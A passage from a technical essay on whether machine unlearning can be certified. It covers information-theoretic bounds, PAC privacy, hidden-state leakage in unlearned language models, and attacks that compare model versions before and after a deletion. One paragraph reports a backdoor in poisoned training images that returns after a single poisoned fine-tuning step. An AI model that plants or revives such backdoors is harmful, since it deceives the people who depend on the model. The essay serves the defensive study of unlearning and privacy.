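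Goldfeld and colleagues also work with mixtures of Gaussians, but they estimate the information for the whole population of inputs from which the dataset was drawn. The number of samples needed then grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. For one small network, their theorem required four billion samples for an error of about 0.8, although four million were enough in practice.

There is also a formula that needs no simulation. Let S be the variance of the code before the noise, averaged over d coordinates, and σ² the variance of the noise in each coordinate. If r is a Gaussian with the same mean and variances as the noisy code, the KL limit is at most

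I(Z;X) ≤ (d/2) ln(1 + S/σ²).

With 512 coordinates and a signal whose variance is 1% of the noise, this gives 256 × ln 1.01, or 2.55 nats. If an attacker sees one noisy code and guesses which of 5,000 equally likely inputs produced it, the general form of Fano's inequality implies that the guess is wrong at least 62% of the time. This bound is a certificate because it holds for every attack on that code.

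The bound's tightness depends on the shape of the signal. *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) studies a general version that allows correlated coordinates, and proves that the gap between the bound and the true mutual information equals the KL divergence from the noisy output's distribution to a Gaussian. If the 5,000 signals are equally strong and point in unrelated directions, this gap is only a few hundredths of a nat. The conversion into an error rate is looser. The best attack in that case succeeds about 9% of the time, while Fano's inequality allows up to 38%, because it also has to hold for codes that treat records less evenly. For example, a code that identified 27% of the records exactly and gave all the others the same value would also contain about 2.5 nats.

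### The cost in accuracy

In this example the noise has ten times the standard deviation of the signal. If the encoder used the whole signal to indicate the class, with class centres equally far apart, the best possible classifier would be right about 78% of the time with ten classes and about 42% with 100. The original networks in Almudévar and Ortega's class-forgetting experiments scored about 93% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100. A developer could limit the loss of accuracy by shrinking the signal only for forgotten images, but when those images were chosen at random, Almudévar and Ortega's map could not suppress them without ruining accuracy on the others.

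Experiments with noisy networks also suggest that useful classifiers tolerate far less noise than this. Goldfeld and colleagues trained four-layer networks on MNIST with Gaussian noise in every hidden layer. The networks made 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 86 at 0.2, and about 2,200 at 0.5. If the signal has variance 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a limit of 412 nats for 512 coordinates, and lowering the limit to 2.55 nats would take a standard deviation of 10. The comparison is rough because the scale of the activations varies between networks.

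Even a perfect classifier can't have a very strong certificate of this kind. A code that reveals only which of ten equally common classes an image belongs to contains 2.30 nats of information about the image. An attacker who sees this code still has 500 candidates among the 5,000 forgotten images and picks the right one 0.2% of the time, but Fano's inequality, given only the 2.30 nats, allows a success rate of up to 35%. A developer could get a tighter guarantee by limiting I(Z;X|Y), the information the code reveals about the image beyond its class. This is zero for the code above, which limits the attacker's success rate to exactly 0.2%.

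### Certified limits in 2025 and 2026

Among recent work, PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy comes closest to a usable certificate. The developer sets a budget B, in nats, for what a release may reveal about the secret training data, and measures how much the release varies across possible training sets. If the release is a single number with variance λ, Gaussian noise of variance λ/(2B) is enough, because the noisy-channel formula then bounds the information revealed by ½ ln(1 + 2B), which is at most B. As *PAC to the Future* (2026) notes, the noise's standard deviation is proportional to B^(−1/2), so a budget one quarter as large requires twice the standard deviation.

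Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, add such noise to a classifier's predictions. In their setting, every record in a pool has an even chance of being in the training set. On CIFAR-10, they reach 87.79% accuracy with a budget of 2⁻³² nats per query. Users may choose each query based on earlier answers, which could reveal more than the sum of the individual budgets. Zhu and colleagues therefore adjust the noise to what an observer could already have inferred, and prove that the total information revealed is then at most that sum. A million queries reveal at most 0.00023 nats, which limits any membership attack to 51.08% accuracy for every record in the pool.

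This is a certified upper limit at a useful accuracy, but it limits what the predictions reveal about the training set, not I(Z;X). A good model's prediction for a given image barely changes when the training set does, so a little noise hides the difference. Predictions and representations do have to differ from one image to another, and noise that hides which image produced them tends to hide its class as well. Zhu and colleagues' result therefore supports the third view, that a guarantee should concern what training left behind, although it protects the predictions and not the weights. The method is computationally demanding, because the developer must calculate each prediction under every candidate training set. It also protects against leaks in general and has no step that removes a particular record.

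*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies the framework to text generation. It notes that the noise depends on the number of directions in which the output varies rather than its number of coordinates, which helps when outputs are large but stable. A provider could still claim to add the noise without doing so. *PAC to the Future* combines PAC privacy with zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a provider prove that it followed the procedure.

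None of these papers certifies input information for a set of forgotten records. An experiment could settle whether anyone can do so usefully. It would take a deployed encoder that adds a stated amount of noise and use the simulation described above to calculate I(Z;X|Y) on a forget set of randomly chosen images. The developer would then raise the noise until the limit gave an acceptable attack rate, and compare the encoder's accuracy with that of a retrained model. If the two accuracies were within about a point on a dataset such as CIFAR-10, the certificate would be practical. For source information, the simulated value would have to fall within the range of several retrained models with the same noise, since zero is not always the right target.

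## How far the data-processing inequality carries a guarantee

Suppose a developer does have a tight upper limit on the information in one layer. The data-processing inequality extends the limit to everything the network computes from that layer, but not to anything it computed earlier. For an input X, an early layer Z₁, a late layer Z₂ and an output G, the chain X → Z₁ → Z₂ → G gives

I(X;G) ≤ I(X;Z₂) ≤ I(X;Z₁).

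An upper bound on I(X;Z₂) limits the information about X in the output Z₂, but not in Z₁, because Z₂ may discard any amount of the information in Z₁.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* proves that no score based on outputs can show that the hidden layers have forgotten. Given any model whose outputs pass every test, one can widen a hidden layer to include all the features of the original model and connect these extra features to the output with weights of zero. The outputs stay the same on every input, so the model still passes, but a probe of the hidden layer can recover whatever it could recover from the original.

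A clean late layer is similarly weak evidence that earlier layers are clean. In one of the paper's experiments, 1% of the training images carried a backdoor and the defender had found a tenth of them. Editing a single layer cut the backdoor's success rate from 77–100%, depending on the trigger type, to 1.5–7.8%. After an edit to the last layer, one training step on 120 clean and eight poisoned images brought the rate back to at least 76%. The same step on a clean model left the rate at 1–2%.

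The inequality holds for mutual information but not for a probe's score, which can rise from one layer to the next. After an edit to a digit classifier, a linear probe explained 1.4% of the variance in the forget label at the edited layer and 46% one layer later. The later layer can't have created that information, so the edited layer must have contained it in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

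The guarantee also requires the measured layer to be the only route to the output. In a language model, later layers at one position also use the hidden states at earlier positions, so a bound on the information in a single position's middle-layer state doesn't apply to the next-token prediction.

### Who each limit covers

A limit on I(Z;X) protects a forgotten input from someone who sees its representation or output but not the input, such as an eavesdropper who intercepts Z when a phone computes it and sends it to a server. People who query a model already know the input, because they chose it, but they may learn something about a training record R. The relevant chain is then R → W → answers. Golatkar and colleagues' lemma implies that a limit on what the weights W reveal about R covers every answer, however many queries the attacker makes.

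| What the attacker sees | What a guarantee must limit |
|---|---|
| The output for an input the attacker can't see | I(G;X), or I(Z;X) at a layer through which everything passes |
| The representation of such an input | I(Z;X) at that layer or an earlier one |
| Answers to the attacker's own queries | What all the answers together reveal about R, or I(W;R) |
| The weights | I(W;R) |
| The weights before and after deletion, W and W′ | I(W,W′;R) |

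A limit that depends on noise holds only for the number of codes assumed in the calculation. In the earlier example with 512 coordinates, one noisy code contained at most 2.55 nats about which of 5,000 images produced it. Averaging four codes of the same image cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the limit to 10 nats, more than the 8.52 needed to identify the image. Someone who has the weights can avoid the limit by running the encoder without noise.

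### Before and after a deletion

Two releases can reveal a secret that neither contains. Let a "model" be one bit, which is 1 if the training records contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Alice's record is a secret bit, and Bob's is a fair coin flip. The model trained on both is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Alice's bit is, because Bob's bit acts as a random mask. After Alice's deletion, exact retraining returns Bob's bit, which is also independent of Alice's. But anyone who has both models can compare them: if they differ, Alice's bit is 1. By the chain rule,

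I(R;W,W′) = I(R;W) + I(R;W′|W) = 0 + ln 2.

*CRFU* aims to stop an attacker who compares outputs from before and after a deletion. The inequality shows that the two sets of outputs reveal no more than the two representations. But *CRFU* then treats the information about all the data before deletion, minus the information about the retained data afterwards, as the most the attacker can learn. In the example, if Alice's bit is also a fair coin flip, this difference is ln 2 − ln 2 = 0, but the attacker learns ln 2. No later deletion can reduce what the first release revealed, since I(R;W,W′) is at least I(R;W).

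*Forgetting by Rewriting* measured this leak in small ridge regressions, for which deletion exactly matches retraining. A membership attack on the new model alone did no better than chance. Given the old model as well, the attack reached an AUC of 0.953 for a batch of 250 deletions and 0.9998 for a single one. Comparing the two models exposes a single deleted record because the change in the weights is that record's feature vector, multiplied by a matrix that summarises the retained data and scaled by the old model's error on the record. Returning only class labels brought the attack close to chance on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

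The threat is realistic for any model whose weights people can download. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) studies attackers who hold the weights from both before and after unlearning. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), the attacker has saved an earlier version of a language model, or its output scores, and uses the differences from the unlearned model to guide text extraction. Under this attack, exact unlearning significantly increased leakage of the deleted text. Auditors face a trade-off because some of the verification tests in the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* also require the models from before and after deletion.

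A service can also keep information outside the released weights. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) shows that an algorithm can satisfy an unlearning guarantee for each release and still reveal deleted data over many releases, because its internal state retains that data. The paper therefore requires a deletion mechanism to keep no secret state that deleted records may have influenced. It shows too that when people choose deletion requests after seeing earlier models, protecting the deleted records requires protecting the remaining ones as well.

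### Splitting general from specific information

Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025), in *LoTUS*, use the reasoning behind the inequality to separate what a model should forget from what it may keep. Let X be an image from the whole dataset, X_f an image from the forget set that they derive from X by filtering, and G the model's output for X_f. Since X → X_f → G is a Markov chain,

I(G;X_f) = I(G;X) + I(G;X_f|X).

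They call the first term on the right global information, such as the body shape that cats share. The second is subset-specific information, such as one cat's fur pattern, and unlearning should remove it.

The equation holds for any function, even an untrained network. The size of each term depends on how X and X_f are related. The subset-specific term is zero for every model if X determines X_f, as filtering suggests, while the global term is zero if the two images are independent.

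The cat example fits better if X_f is a random forgotten image of the same class as X. Suppose there are two cats and two dogs, all equally likely, and the model gives each a different output. The total mutual information is then ln 4, of which ln 2 identifies the class and ln 2 identifies the image within it. A retrained model that also gives the four images different outputs has the same ln 2 of subset-specific information, although *LoTUS* assumes this term is zero after retraining. The split therefore doesn't isolate what a model learned from the forget set.

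The method uses neither term. Spartalis and colleagues invoke Fano's inequality to replace them with an accuracy target: the unlearned model should be as accurate on forgotten images as the original is on unseen ones. This target doesn't follow from Fano's inequality, which would here concern identifying the image, not its class. The target is still sensible, because the forgotten images are new to a retrained model.

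To reach the target, they train a copy of the model to imitate the original's predictions on forgotten images, after adding noise and smoothing the predictions with a temperature of

exp(2 × (accuracy on forgotten images − accuracy on unseen images)).

The temperature is 1.22 when the two accuracies are 100% and 90%, and falls to 1 (no smoothing) when they match. In a test that removed 10% of CIFAR-100 from a ResNet-18, four accuracies differed from the retrained model's by 12 points on average, compared with 16.5 for the best of eight rival methods. The four were accuracy on forgotten, retained and test images, and the accuracy of a membership attack. This is a good result for outputs, but the test did not examine the hidden layers.

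### Hidden states in language models

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examine the hidden layers directly in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, beginning with a theorem. Let X be the text so far, Z the last hidden state, G the next token and S the sensitive content of the answer. The final layer gives every possible token a score, and adding the same constant to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if moving Z in a direction v changes every score by the same amount, to within ε, the probabilities barely change.

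Let m_S be the average position along v of the hidden states with content S, and suppose that individual positions vary around it with Gaussian noise of variance τ². Then

I(S;Z) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(m_S)/τ²) and I(S;G|X) ≤ ε² Var(m_S).

N is the entropy power of m_S, which is the variance of a Gaussian with the same differential entropy (the continuous version of entropy). If m_S is Gaussian with variance 1, and τ² and ε are both 0.01, the hidden state contains at least 2.3 nats of information about S, and the second bound is 0.0001 nats.

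The first bound is zero, and so guarantees nothing, when the secret has finitely many values, such as a year or one of 400 answers. This is because m_S then has a differential entropy of minus infinity, which makes N(m_S) zero. For example, if S is yes or no, m_S is 1 or −1 and τ is 0.1, then Z reveals S almost perfectly, but the bound is still zero.

The second bound doesn't measure leakage. The text so far determines Z, so once X is given, the next token can't reveal anything more about S. I(S;G|X) is therefore zero for every model, even one that outputs the secret verbatim. The proof also assumes noise that is independent of X and S, although in this setting X and S determine it. Dropping X from both the assumption and the second bound repairs both faults, because differences between prompts can then supply the noise. The general conclusion that hidden states can carry information about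 S even when outputs reveal none still holds, because the zero-weight construction proves it without noise.

In both arguments, S is a concept, not a training record, and the weights are fixed. I(S;Z) can therefore be high because the model learned the concept from other sources or because the prompt reveals it.

### Reading the layers

For each layer of each unlearned model, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder to generate the correct answers from the hidden states, using 80% of the forget set for training and the rest for testing. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a party for Elton John, an unlearned model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

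On the TOFU benchmark, which has 400 forgotten questions about 20 fictitious authors, almost every method leaked more from its hidden states than from its outputs. On MUSE-News, three of the five methods reproduced almost none of the forgotten articles, yet decoders recovered substantial amounts of text from several layers. On WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge, three methods scored close to zero at the output but not in the hidden layers. RMU, the method that pushes hidden states towards a random vector, did better than two other methods on multiple-choice questions but was much more vulnerable to the decoder.

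These results show that suppressing an answer at the output often leaves it easy to recover. They are weaker evidence that the hidden states retain information about the training data, because the decoder's weights, D, can also contain information about S. The data-processing inequality therefore limits the information in the decoder's answers about S to I(S;Z,D), not I(S;Z). TOFU has 20 forgotten questions per author, so if questions about one author fall on both sides of the decoder's train-test split, the decoder may learn facts in training that help it on the test. A decoder trained on a model that had never seen these authors would show how much those facts help, but the only reference model in the experiments is the original, which was trained on the forget set.

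Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a training method, PARS, which repeatedly trains decoders on four layers and changes the model so that the decoders fail. An upper limit on the information in the first of these layers across all positions would also apply to the other three. A decoder's failure doesn't establish such a limit, so PARS has to test each layer.

| | Original | Best rival | PARS |
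|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU: correct answers | 26.7 | 15.6 | 13.0 |
| TOFU: leakage over 64 sampled answers | 84.3 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
| TOFU: correct answers after brief retraining on forgotten data | – | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| MUSE-News: verbatim recall after the same attack | – | 39.5 | 26.8 |

Lower scores are better throughout. PARS improves clearly on the last test and slightly or not at all on the others. The paper's introduction describes larger gains, including "perfect" forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% cut in leakage over 64 samples, but the scores in its results amount to a cut of about 13%. PARS also lowered a membership score on TOFU from −1.8 to −104.6, while no other method went below −6.3. The paper treats lower as better here too, but a score so far from all the others could itself mark a text as deleted, and we can't know what a normal score would be without a retrained model.

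### Models that never saw the data

For image classifiers, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* includes the missing comparison. The researchers froze each model's features and trained a new linear classifier on the full dataset, including the forgotten class. The table gives accuracy on that class.

| One class forgotten (%) | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, new classifier | CIFAR-100, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
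| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 77.4 | 85.2 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 79.0 |
| SALUN | 0.0 | 92.6 | 77.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 67.2 |

NegGrad+ raises the model's error on forgotten images while training on retained ones. On CIFAR-10, random labelling and SALUN leave the class much easier to recover than retraining does, which suggests a trace of training. On CIFAR-100, a model that never saw the class reaches 85.2%, so 79% does not suggest a trace there. The paper attributes the 85.2% to features that transfer well to new classes.

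The paper attributes the zeros at the output to unlearning mostly turning the last layer's weight vector for the forgotten class away from that class's features. Updating only the last layer worked about as well on output tests. The paper therefore sets each class's weight vector equal to its average feature vector, so that a method can't hide the class without moving the features. It reports that this consistently makes the forgotten class harder to recover than retraining does, but its results show this in 19 of 30 cases. In some of those cases the accuracy is far below the retrained model's (31.2% on CIFAR-10 for one method), which is over-unlearning if retraining is the standard.

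*Erased, but Not Gone* compared unlearned models with ten retrained ones and used another retrained model as a control. On forgotten images from CIFAR-10, the similarity between pairs of retrained models ranged from 0.777 to 0.836, where 1 means the same geometry. The control fell within the retrained range on five of six measures, and its result on the sixth was unclear. All seven unlearning methods fell outside the retrained range on at least four measures.

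A model can fall outside the range because unlearning damaged it as well as because it still remembers the class, so the researchers also trained the models further on five forgotten images. Seven of the ten retrained models relearned the class, after 44 to 48 passes through the data. Models unlearned with SSD, which weakens the weights most important to the forget set, needed only 25 to 35 passes and kept higher accuracy on the other classes. These results are better evidence that the SSD models kept a trace of the class than a difference in geometry is.

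The same design would test this for TOFU. Researchers would fine-tune several copies of the base model on only the retained authors, then train identical decoders on every layer of these copies and of the unlearned model. All questions about a given author would go in either the decoder's training set or its test set, so that the decoder couldn't learn details about the test authors in training. If the decoder recovered more from the unlearned model than from any of the copies, and the gap persisted across repeated runs, the excess would be a trace of training on the forgotten authors. If the scores were similar, the decoder's training or the base model's general knowledge would be enough to explain them, though a different decoder might still find a trace.
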